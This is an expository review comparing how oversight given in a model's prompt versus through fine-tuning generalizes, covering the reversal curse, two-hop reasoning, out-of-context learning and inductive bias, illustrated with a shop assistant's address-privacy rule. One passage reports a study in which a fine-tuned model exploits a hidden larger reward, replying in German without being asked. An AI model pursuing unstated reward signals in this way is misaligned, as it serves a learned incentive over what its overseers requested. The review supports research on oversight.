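# Does oversight given in context generalize differently from oversight given by fine-tuning?

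## The two channels and what a fair comparison requires

Oversight of a language model is the information people supply to make the model behave as they intend: rules, demonstrations, corrections, labels or rewards. Developers can put this information in the text the model reads when it answers, or they can train the model further on it, after which the model no longer needs that text. Commercial developers commonly do both. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, the text that opens conversations with the model, includes a rule about leaving out bullet points when a user asks for none. Anthropic also trains its models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and conduct it wants. Experiments are needed to determine whether a lesson generalizes equally far by both routes, and a badly designed experiment can easily give the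 wrong answer.

### How text and training each change the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, written together as θ, which number in the billions in a large model. Pretraining sets the weights by going through an enormous body of text and adjusting θ to raise the probability of the token that came next.

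Write x for a user's request, y for the answer and c for a piece of oversight. In-context oversight puts c in front of x and leaves θ alone. The program draws the answer from

p_θ(y | c, x) = p_θ(y₁ | c, x) · p_θ(y₂ | c, x, y₁) · p_θ(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) · …

so that c bears on every token of the answer. When c holds examples or information that the model uses to handle a new case, researchers speak of in-context learning. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that mathematically this does count as learning, although the model stores nothing and relies on its prior knowledge and whatever examples the prompt holds.

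Fine-tuning oversight changes the weights. In its commonest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests with target answers and lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over all the tokens of all the targets. The loss falls as the targets become more probable. Many small adjustments turn θ into θ′, and from then on the program draws answers from p_θ′(y | x), with c gone. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken the prompt to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

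Reinforcement learning also changes the weights but needs no target text. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Either kind of training can update all the weights, or it can keep the original θ fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can later detach. LoRA is the usual adapter design.

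Standing rules in a prompt usually go in the system prompt, text that the developer sets ahead of the user's messages. Developers and users may want different things, so AI companies also decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply, and an earlier version of the Spec put OpenAI first, the developer second and the user last. To the extent that models follow such an order, they do so because their makers trained them to. In-context oversight of a commercial model therefore depends on earlier fine-tuning, and an experiment that puts rules in such a model's prompt tests an ability that training has already improved.

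The two channels are closer mathematically than they look. Inside the model, an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text and passes the result to a layer with a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W gives the same output with the context removed, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The computer never carries out this update; it is a description of what the context does. It would be a mistake to conclude that prompting and fine-tuning must generalize alike. Both a and δ depend on the request, so the equivalent update is a new one for each request, while a fine-tuned model answers every request with the same θ′.

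### One rule by both routes

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders, and the developer wants it to follow the rule "Do not disclose a customer's address." To give the rule in context, the developer writes it into the system prompt. When someone asks for Ana Duarte's address, the model computes its answer from the rule and the question together, and it should decline.

The developer could instead use fine-tuning, and might write five hundred dialogues in which somebody asks for an address and the assistant declines, train the model on them, and deploy it without the sentence in its context. Or the developer might train the model on the sentence itself, reworded many times in the style of a staff handbook. This second method makes the model more likely to recite the rule, but whether the model then declines depends on out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a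 conclusion from material that appeared only in training.

| Form of oversight | In the prompt | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The sentence itself | The sentence as training text, or dialogues that obey it |
| Demonstrations | Sample dialogues ahead of the user's message | The same dialogues as target texts |
| Documents | The shop's privacy handbook | The handbook as training text |
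| Labels | Past replies marked "allowed" or "not allowed" | The mark as the target to predict |
| Rewards | Scores written beside past replies | Scores that drive the change in the weights |

Rules, demonstrations, documents and labels are text, so a developer can give a model identical strings in context or by fine-tuning. Rewards are harder to match across the two channels, because a score in a prompt is text for the model to interpret, whereas in reinforcement learning the score is used to calculate the update to the model's parameters θ.

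The developer meant the rule to cover people other than Ana Duarte, and other wordings. It should hold when the user asks where she lives, when the question comes in Portuguese, and when the request is indirect, such as which of three tram stops is nearest her door. Indirect cases are hard even for a system whose only job is to apply a rule. *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a model that checks dialogues against rules its users write, gives an example. The rule is "Do not share internal company policies", and the reply describes, step by step, how employees inspect an item. The reply never mentions a policy, but the worked answer counts it as a breach and rates the ambiguity as medium.

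Some cases also involve conflicts with other duties. A courier needs the address to deliver a parcel, and an ambulance dispatcher may need it within a minute. The sentence alone does not settle these cases, so a developer who wants a particular outcome has to specify it.

A developer choosing between the channels needs to know how far the lesson extends across such cases, and also whether the model learned the intended lesson, because five hundred refusals fit several lessons equally well. They fit "never disclose a customer's address", but they also fit "never give any address", and a model that learned the second rule would refuse to tell a customer where the shop is. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer one generalization over another that fits its data equally well, and the two channels may have different inductive biases.

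Finally, people may want to inspect the lesson and remove it. Anyone with access to the prompt can read a rule in it, though Lawfare notes that companies other than Anthropic keep their system prompts private. Deleting the rule is also simple, provided the model recomputes the intermediate results it has stored for the text that follows. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that those results already contain information from the deleted passage. Hiding only the passage's own stored results therefore leaves that information in place. Fine-tuning leaves no passage to find, but the developer can still undo the change if they kept it in an adapter or saved the old weights.

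### What an experiment can hold equal, and what it cannot

A matched comparison gives the same data to the same model, once in context and once by fine-tuning, and then runs the same tests. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) observed in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most early studies had instead compared in-context learning in very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, with fine-tuning in models as small as 350 million. They compared the two methods within one model family, OPT, at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights, using equal numbers of examples. The models had to learn to label pairs of sentences. In-context learning often did not show the advantage on unfamiliar data that earlier work had reported, and with 16 examples a fine-tuned model of 6.7 billion weights did about as well as a prompted one of 30 billion. Much of the apparent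 difference between the channels was therefore due to model size.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires equal models, equal data, and a score that means the same thing for both models. Raw probabilities don't meet the last requirement. If the fine-tuned model gives a correct answer a higher probability than the prompted model does, we can't tell whether the new weights or the different prompt caused the difference. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measure whether each model rates correct strings above near misses. For the address rule, the equivalent test would check whether the model separates requests it should refuse from similar requests it should answer, such as a customer asking where the shop is.

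The form of the prompt needs the same care. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, examined a prompt of three example dialogues and some rules that earlier researchers had credited with turning a merely pretrained model into an assistant. With this prompt, Mistral-7B scored 7.00 on the first turn of a standard conversation test. With the same settings for picking tokens but no prompt, it scored 6.61, so the settings accounted for most of the prompt's apparent effect. Chlon and Huang warn more generally that a context with no information about the question can still improve the answer by showing the expected format and subject area. They propose a control text of the same form with irrelevant content, which for the shop might be five hundred dialogues about opening hours.

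Other differences between the channels can't be matched. Fine-tuning needs a learning rate, a schedule and a number of passes over the data, while in-context learning has no such explicit settings, as Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They matched the examples and even their order, but still had to choose the training settings. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 50 passes. Repeating the examples in a prompt is not equivalent, because it made the models worse in their tests. They compared each channel at its own best setting, and they suspect that some earlier studies favoured prompting because they fine-tuned for only one or a few passes.

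Comparing each method at its best is sensible, but for fine-tuning it requires choosing among the models saved during training. When Mosbach and colleagues chose by performance on familiar data, only the largest models did well on unfamiliar data. When they chose by performance on the unfamiliar data, smaller models did well too, but this gives fine-tuning an advantage because the test data is used to select the model.

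Length is another obstacle. Thirty-two examples from one of Mosbach and colleagues' datasets exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens. Limits are now far larger, but the problem remains. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues could fit whole training sets in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but for the largest sets they kept only one document in eight because longer contexts caused interference. The sets were partly redundant, so the cut may have mattered little, but the two channels no longer received exactly the same data. Compute can't be matched either, because fine-tuning uses a lot of it once, during training, while a long prompt adds some to every answer.

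### What the experiments taught

Most of these experiments taught facts, labels or personas rather than oversight. Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested, among other things, whether a model could reverse them. Mosbach and colleagues taught labels for sentences, Confavreux and colleagues taught labels for pairs of numbers, and Ghosh and colleagues taught the grammar of made-up strings. The post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* concerns harmless facts about a historical figure that lead a model to adopt the figure's persona. Its comparison is also unmatched, because the in-context tests used Llama 3 and the fine-tuning used GPT-4.1.

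Such results are relevant to the address rule, because learning from marked replies which ones are allowed is a labelling task, and applying a handbook means drawing conclusions from a set of statements. But these experiments don't test obedience, since nobody in them wants the model to break the rule and no other duty competes with it.

Two experiments come closer to a fair comparison. In one, Zhao and colleagues gave base models between 3 and 4,000 demonstrations of good assistant answers, either in the prompt or through supervised fine-tuning. With high-quality demonstrations, the two channels scored almost the same on the first turn of a conversation. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly ahead, and prompting with demonstrations did worse than using none. The researchers attributed this to overfitting to the style of the examples. The comparison is matched and uses real demonstrations,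 but it was run on 2024 models and concerns general helpfulness more than any prohibition.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, taught models actual rules, using synthetic business policies for how an assistant should complete tasks. One version of the model had the policy in its prompt. Another was trained with SFT on up to 30,000 worked cases and had only a short policy identifier in its prompt. On policies with conditions nested three deep, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 53% of tasks with the policy in the prompt and 36% after the largest training run. The older Qwen2.5-32B, which could barely use the document, succeeded in 1% with the policy in the prompt and 52% after training. So the better channel depended on how well the model could follow a long prompt. But the prompted model had the policy while the trained one had thousands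 of solved cases, so the gap cannot be attributed to the channel alone. Neither experiment gives a model the same prohibition through each channel and then tests it on paraphrases, indirect requests, other languages and competing duties.

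## Reversing and combining facts learned in context or by fine-tuning

A developer who gives the shop's assistant a staff handbook, in the prompt or as training text, will want it to act on things the handbook implies but doesn't state. For example, if one page says that home addresses are class C data and another says that staff never disclose class C data, the assistant has to combine the two to work out that it should not disclose a home address. Researchers have mostly studied such inferences with invented facts about celebrities, animals and married couples, so their results are evidence about what a model can conclude from a handbook, but not about whether it will follow the handbook.

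### The reversal curse

The simplest of these inferences is reversal, which means inferring "B is A" after learning only "A is B". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each celebrity had 30 paraphrases for each order used, making 3,600 examples in total.

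When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced the right description for 50.0% of names and the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. With the order reversed, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. A model can score zero and still have learned something, so the researchers also tested whether the description made the right name more probable than a random one. They found no detectable difference in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. Changing the training settings, using a Llama model and training on a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help either.

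GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with facts about real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities tested, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

Another of their experiments comes closer to oversight. They trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, added worked examples for 1,000 of them, and tested the models on the rest. The models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions took the form "Answer Q with A", but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when the form was "Answer with A when you see Q". So if a developer trains a model on rules, the order of situation and response within each rule may matter.

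The curse did not appear when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 reversed the statements with 100% accuracy at nearly every size, and even the smallest model, with 350 million weights, got 96.67% in one direction. But this test was much easier, because each prompt held a single fact to reverse and three examples of how to do it, while the fine-tuned models had to distinguish 90 celebrities.

### Why order matters in training and not in a prompt

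Take the training document "A is B", where A is the name and B the description, and ignore the word "is". Its loss has two parts:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(A) − log p_θ(B | A)

Lowering the first part of the loss makes A more probable at the start of a document, and lowering the second makes B more probable after A. The reversed question depends on p_θ(A | B), which does not appear in the loss.

In probability theory the two conditional probabilities are tied together by Bayes's theorem:

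p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / [p(B | A) p(A) + p(B | not A) p(not A)]

Suppose the name A has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the description B has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after any name. If learning raises p(B | A) to one half without changing p(A) or the probability of B after other names, Bayes' rule requires p(A | B) to rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3. A language model doesn't have to follow this rule, because it computes the two probabilities in separate runs on different inputs. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce B after A. The same adjustment could in principle also make it more likely to produce A after B, but the loss doesn't reward that. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the update "myopic".

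When a question about B follows "A is B" in the prompt, the model's attention layers compare the question's tokens with all the earlier ones. They can find the earlier mention of B and gather information from the text around it, including A. The model then only has to copy A from the prompt, rather than retrieve it from the weights. The order of A and B in the sentence hardly matters, because the question comes after both.

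*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) supports this account. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B and found that ordinary next-token training left reversal accuracy near 0%. They then changed each training example to show the fact with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. When A was blanked out, the model had to produce A with B already in view. Reversal accuracy rose to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense creatures. When the researchers never blanked out A, accuracy fell back to 0%. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other.

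The reversal curse comes from next-token training, so it need not affect every way of changing weights. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a diffusion language model, which does not have to predict text from left to right, avoided the curse at every scale of data tested. Developers can also train ordinary models on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues did this by adding a reversed copy of each training string, keeping names intact.

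Models may also be able to learn reversal as a skill. In a preliminary test in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 facts about mothers and was then trained on the reversed form of 50. This helped it reverse the other 50, and the benefit grew with the time spent memorizing. Berglund and colleagues had also included some facts in both orders, which did not help models reverse the rest, but they mixed everything into one stage of training.

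### The same facts through both channels

Lampinen and colleagues followed up on these observations with a matched comparison on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They reused the 3,600 celebrity examples and added three sets of their own. The first contained 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, each repeated in ten training examples. In the test, the model had to choose between a statement such as "glon are less dangerous than femp" and its opposite. The second contained 69 syllogisms, each a pair of premises from which a conclusion may follow.

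The third set was a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, modelled on the real world but with invented words. The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. If gruds are a type of abmes, and abmes are rony, the model should infer that gruds are rony. For some categories, the articles gave only the parent category, and the test covered everything that followed from it. The researchers call these category holdouts.

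In every test, the model's answer was the candidate statement to which it assigned the highest probability. The last column of the table refers to a third method, in which the researchers added inferences to the training data.

| Test | Facts in context | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Near ceiling | Near zero | About as good as in context |
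| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Better than plain fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Behind in-context learning | Better than in context |
| Syllogisms | Much better than plain fine-tuning | Above chance | Better overall than in context |
| Hierarchy: reversals and syllogisms | Clearly better than plain fine-tuning | Above chance on reversals | Often better than in context |
| Hierarchy: category holdouts | Barely better than plain fine-tuning | Poor | Still poor |

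The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than chance, since each question offered four names and guessing would get a quarter right. The score was this low because the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been producing during training, and the right name was never one of those. Part of the gap thus reflects how often the model had been trained to produce each name. The later paper *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) removed this handicap by also training the model to output every name at random, with no description before it. Plain fine-tuning still failed completely, even when the model had 16 attempts at each question.

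The smaller gap on nonsense creatures seems to come from weaker in-context learning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names in the celebrity set with nonsense, in-context accuracy dropped there too. They suspect a model uses a long prompt less well when it has no prior associations with the words in it. This is mildly reassuring for in-context oversight, since a real handbook is written in ordinary language.

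The hierarchy shows that a fine-tuned model can avoid the reversal curse when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Suppose the training text says "birds include eagles" and the test asks whether eagles are a type of bird. If other articles say that eagles have wings, the model can reach the answer by association, without reversing the original statement. A handbook that mentions addresses in many places might help in the same way, though association is a risky basis for a rule with exceptions.

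It is less clear why in-context learning barely helped with the category holdouts. Part of the reason may be that the researchers kept only one document in eight when they shortened the prompts, which could easily have removed a fact that appeared only once.

They also ran a preliminary test of procedures, which are closer to rules than facts are. The model had to learn an invented operation on mathematical expressions, which turns 64ˣ into x⁶⁴ and "sin" into "meep", and then apply it to new combinations. In-context learning generally did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

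### One syllogism, three ways

One of the 69 syllogisms has the premises "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon." The test gives the terms yomp and troff and compares six statements about them, each using "all", "some" or "no" with the terms in either order. The right answer is "All troff are yomp."

When the prompt contains the premises along with the other syllogisms, the model can attend to both premises as it rates the six statements. It still has to find them among many similar sentences and identify glon as the link between them.

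After plain fine-tuning, the prompt contains "yomp" and "troff" but not "glon". Training made "yomp" more probable after "All glon are" and "glon" more probable after "All troff are", but no training example put "yomp" after "All troff are". The model may still favour the right answer, because words that appeared in the same example have become associated. However, these associations depend too little on logic. "All troff are glon" and "Some glon are yomp" imply nothing about how troff and yomp are related, but training on them would associate the two words about as strongly as if the second sentence were "All glon are yomp". Lampinen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why fine-tuning beat chance but fell well short of in-context learning.

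For the third method, the researchers gave a model the whole training set as context, pointed it to one document, and asked for all the consequences it could find. For this document, a good reply includes "All troff are yomp." They added these replies to the training set and fine-tuned on it, so the model could pass the test by recalling a sentence it had trained on. They also used a second prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of single sentences, so the model could answer the reversal tests by recall too.

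Fine-tuning with added inferences can beat in-context learning because the model draws each inference beforehand, one document at a time, with room to write out its reasoning. A model that has the facts only in its prompt has to find the relevant ones and combine them while it rates the answers, and the long context interferes with this. Extra training may also have made the nonsense words more familiar. The method's success is weak evidence of how far fine-tuning generalizes by itself, since the model still made the inferences in context.

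The shop's developer could similarly have a model read the handbook and write out conclusions such as "Staff never disclose home addresses", remove any that were wrong, and train the assistant on the rest as well. But this seems to help only with the material the model has drawn conclusions from, so a new chapter of the handbook would need its own. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on two hierarchies and added inferences for only one, it did no better on the other than with plain fine-tuning.

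### Written answers and reasoning models

Lampinen and colleagues relied mainly on one model and had it rate ready-made answers, which is easier than writing them. They also tested a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, for which in-context learning was worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms in the hierarchy. So the advantage of in-context learning depends on the model being capable enough to use the information in its prompt. They did not test reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

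Chaudhry and colleagues addressed most of these limits. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, put the entire training set in the prompt for the in-context condition, and required the model to list all the valid answers in its own words. Under this stricter scoring, fine-tuning did poorly even with added inferences, and the researchers had to improve it with reinforcement learning to make the comparison worthwhile. Multiple-choice scoring had probably overstated the fine-tuned models' performance.

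Their own remedy was to fine-tune a model on the facts and then use reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory, writing out what it recalled before answering. On some tests, such as syllogisms, this model did about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt. Unlike the added inferences, this skill carried over to a second hierarchy not used in the reinforcement learning. Writing the facts out puts them in the model's context, where attention can combine them.

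Strict reversals, for which no indirect route exists, remained difficult. When asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled names one at a time (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) and checked the description that went with each. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This sometimes worked, but the model had to recall the right name as a candidate first, and it often made mistakes in checking. The method did better than plain fine-tuning but considerably worse than in-context learning.

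Together with the Gemma-3 results, this is fairly solid evidence, across models and scoring methods, that models reverse facts better when given them in the prompt than when fine-tuned on them. But the replications aren't independent, because Arslan Chaudhry took part in all three studies.

### Combining facts from separate documents

The two premises of each syllogism in the 69-item set appeared next to each other in one training example. But the two sentences about class C data are on different pages of the handbook, and this separation matters a great deal for fine-tuning.

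*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It then tested them on questions that combined the two facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data covered 693 pairs, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could all state the separate facts in the other 243 pairs. They did well on the combined questions about those pairs when they could reason step by step, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

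The researchers first suspected that the model might store the facts in the wrong order. A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to look up Russ's wife, Hay, in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. They trained the first kind of fact into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but this made almost no difference. They now think the difficulty is that training teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the second lookup needs "Hay" as an input, for which the internal representation may be unsuitable. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it back as ordinary text.

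Llama 3 8B could also combine the facts without writing out intermediate steps when both were in the same training document, and when both were in the prompt along with ten unrelated chains. A handbook page that says "home addresses are class C data, which staff never disclose" should therefore work better as training text than the same information split across two pages.

Putting facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them correctly either. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them.

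### What fine-tuning does support

A model can combine a fact learned by fine-tuning with one learned in pretraining. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked for an attribute of that language, such as its creator. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without reasoning aloud. It recalled the new facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the old ones, so it answered roughly a third of the questions it could have answered by combining them. This suggests that an oversight rule taught by fine-tuning will generalize further when it uses familiar concepts, such as "confidential", than when it uses a category the shop has made up.

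A model can also turn a trained description of behaviour into the behaviour itself, though the early results were weak. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as a statement that Pangolin replies in German. They included no examples of these chatbots' replies, then asked the model to answer as each one. This is close to training on a stated rule. With 300 copies of each statement, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, against 2% for a model without this training. With 300 different paraphrases and some example replies from other chatbots, the score was 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model reached 9%. Even small models could repeat the descriptions, so most of the failures came from not acting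 on them.

The same study shows that a trained statement can affect a model more than these scores suggest. The researchers took a LLaMA-7B model trained on the chatbot statements and used reinforcement learning on prompts asking it to write film reviews as Pangolin. The model received a small reward for a positive review and one about ten times larger for replying in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. It soon found the larger reward, and after 500 steps it wrote 88% of its replies in German. A control model trained without the statements about Pangolin never found the larger reward.

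Trained examples can outweigh a trained rule that conflicts with them. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on dialogues in which the assistant always refused to give medical advice, and added statements that it should give advice about certain body parts that the dialogues left out. The statements raised the log-odds of helping by only 0.58 on average. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise in probability from 1% to 3%, although the arithmetic gives slightly less than 2%. In a similar test about the sex of teachers in different countries, the effect of such statements grew little between GPT-3 models of 0.4 and 175 billion weights. It persisted when the statements named countries and the questions named their capitals, so matching words can't fully explain it. Neither this study nor the chatbot study set out to compare the channels, but both suggest that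 a developer shouldn't rely on a sentence in the training data to create an exception to hundreds of demonstrations.

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from induction, where many examples point to one underlying fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and an unnamed "City 50337", which can be identified as Paris only by combining several distances. The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, and could also answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, the models worked out the bias of a coin from individual tosses and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could also invert the function, an apparent exception to the reversal curse, but the researchers point out that a model that has learned that f adds 14 can use what it already knows about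 inverting addition.

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on all five of the study's tasks, and in-context learning failed almost completely on three of them. This is the clearest result favoring fine-tuning over prompting, but the comparison was uneven. The prompts held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. The models could not reason aloud about the examples in the prompt, and in preliminary tests GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5. The researchers also chose tasks that would show the strengths of fine-tuning. However, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, so the shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Demonstrations of good conduct are more like this data than a handbook is, because each demonstration is a single case and the model has to infer the rule behind them.

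## Learning a rule from labelled examples

The shop's developer could also replace the handbook with past replies, each labelled "allowed" or "not allowed". The model then has to work out the rule itself, and the labelled replies, like the five hundred refusals, fit more than one.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose the developer labels eight replies "not allowed" and eight others "allowed". The first eight give a customer's home address. The others are about opening hours and refunds, and contain no address. One rule that fits these labels, h₁, forbids replies that reveal where a customer lives. Another, h₂, forbids replies that contain a street address.

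| Reply | Under h₁ | Under h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marked: "She lives at 14 Mill Lane." | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Marked: "We open at nine." | Allowed | Allowed |
| New: "Our shop is at 3 Station Road." | Allowed | Not allowed |
| New: "She lives above the bakery by the station." | Not allowed | Allowed |

Bayes's theorem gives the odds between the two rules after a learner has seen the marked replies D:

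p(h₁ | D) / p(h₂ | D) = [p(D | h₁) / p(D | h₂)] × [p(h₁) / p(h₂)]

Both rules predict the sixteen marks equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the marks don't change the odds. Sixteen thousand more replies of the same sort would not change them either. The second factor represents the learner's inductive bias. If this bias favours h₂ by nine to one, the learner will probably refuse to say where the shop is. One reply that gives the shop's own address and is marked "allowed" can change this. If the learner expects one mark in twenty to be wrong, that mark has a probability of 95% under h₁ and 5% under h₂, so it multiplies the odds in favour of h₁ by 19 and leaves h₁ ahead by 19 to 9.

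In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose labelled examples fit more than one rule. A typical prompt held sixteen reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. When the models were then given reviews on which sentiment and subject disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, both mostly labelled by sentiment. In the task closest to oversight, labelling toxic comments, the models showed no clear preference between toxicity and features such as the comment's length or the religion it mentioned. If toxicity and religion had coincided in a moderator's sixteen examples, the moderator couldn't have relied on either model to label by toxicity.

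The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the less obvious feature. A written instruction raised the share of answers based on this feature by 24.2 percentage points in the version trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by 2.4 points in the other. Replacing 0 and 1 with words that named the feature, such as "short" and "long", helped both versions. Strong biases were hard to override, however. The instruction-tuned version kept labelling by sentiment when instructions, or even examples that ruled sentiment out, pointed to punctuation. Both models date from 2022 or earlier, and the study did not fine-tune them on the examples it gave them in context.

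### Early comparisons of the two channels

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) suggested that the channels themselves might have opposite biases. Its experiment used items with two features. The model saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then had to label BX. The first feature alone predicts the label, so a rule-based learner gives BX the label of BW. An exemplar-based learner compares BX with whole examples. Since BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, this learner chooses their labels equally often.

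Small transformers trained from scratch were entirely rule-based when the examples were in their weights and exemplar-based when the examples were in context. After training on sequences that required rules, they became rule-based in context too. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, given colours and shapes as the two features, partly relied on rules in context, but a version with 1 billion parameters hardly did. How rule-based a model was therefore depended on training data and scale at least as much as on whether the examples were in context or in weights. The researchers did not test learning from weights in the language models, so their comparison of context and weights covers only the small transformers.

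Mosbach and colleagues showed that earlier claims in favor of in-context learning relied on comparing large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. Their own comparison also tested inductive bias. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the training examples, a model can often succeed by checking whether the sentences use the same words, but this shortcut fails on test pairs like "The guard was thanked by the clerk" and "The guard thanked the clerk".

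With sixteen examples from one dataset and models of equal size, fine-tuning beat prompting on these pairs by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, prompting was ahead by 2 points, and on a second dataset the two methods did equally well. Most of the smaller prompted models did little better than always giving the more common answer, so fine-tuning may have led more because these models struggled with the task than because they relied on the shortcut. Results also varied widely with the choice of examples. On the second dataset, only four of ten prompts led the largest model to do well on the hard pairs.

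### Pairs of numbers with made-up labels

Real sentences have many associations, which make a learner's bias hard to isolate, so Confavreux and colleagues used a task with very few. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line across the grid of 10,000 possible pairs separates the two labels, and its angle defines the task. At 0° or 90° only one of the numbers matters, and at 45° the label depends on which number is larger. Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or through SFT, in the same order for both methods.

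With the line at 30°, the prompted and fine-tuned models learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy over the whole grid, but the fine-tuned model was more confident and the two made different mistakes. After a few examples, the prompted model put the boundary close to the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. It also tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. Over 20 sets of examples for each angle, its boundary was too close to 45° both when the true angle was 30° and when it was 60°. The fine-tuned model also did best at 0°, 45° and 90°, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

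The prompted model was also sensitive to patterns in the order of the labels. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, it gave every query the label that was due next, regardless of the numbers, even when the prompt had shown the same pair with the other label. Patterns that repeated every eight examples had little or no effect. A developer who alternates allowed and forbidden replies in a prompt could run into the same problem, and shuffling them is an easy precaution.

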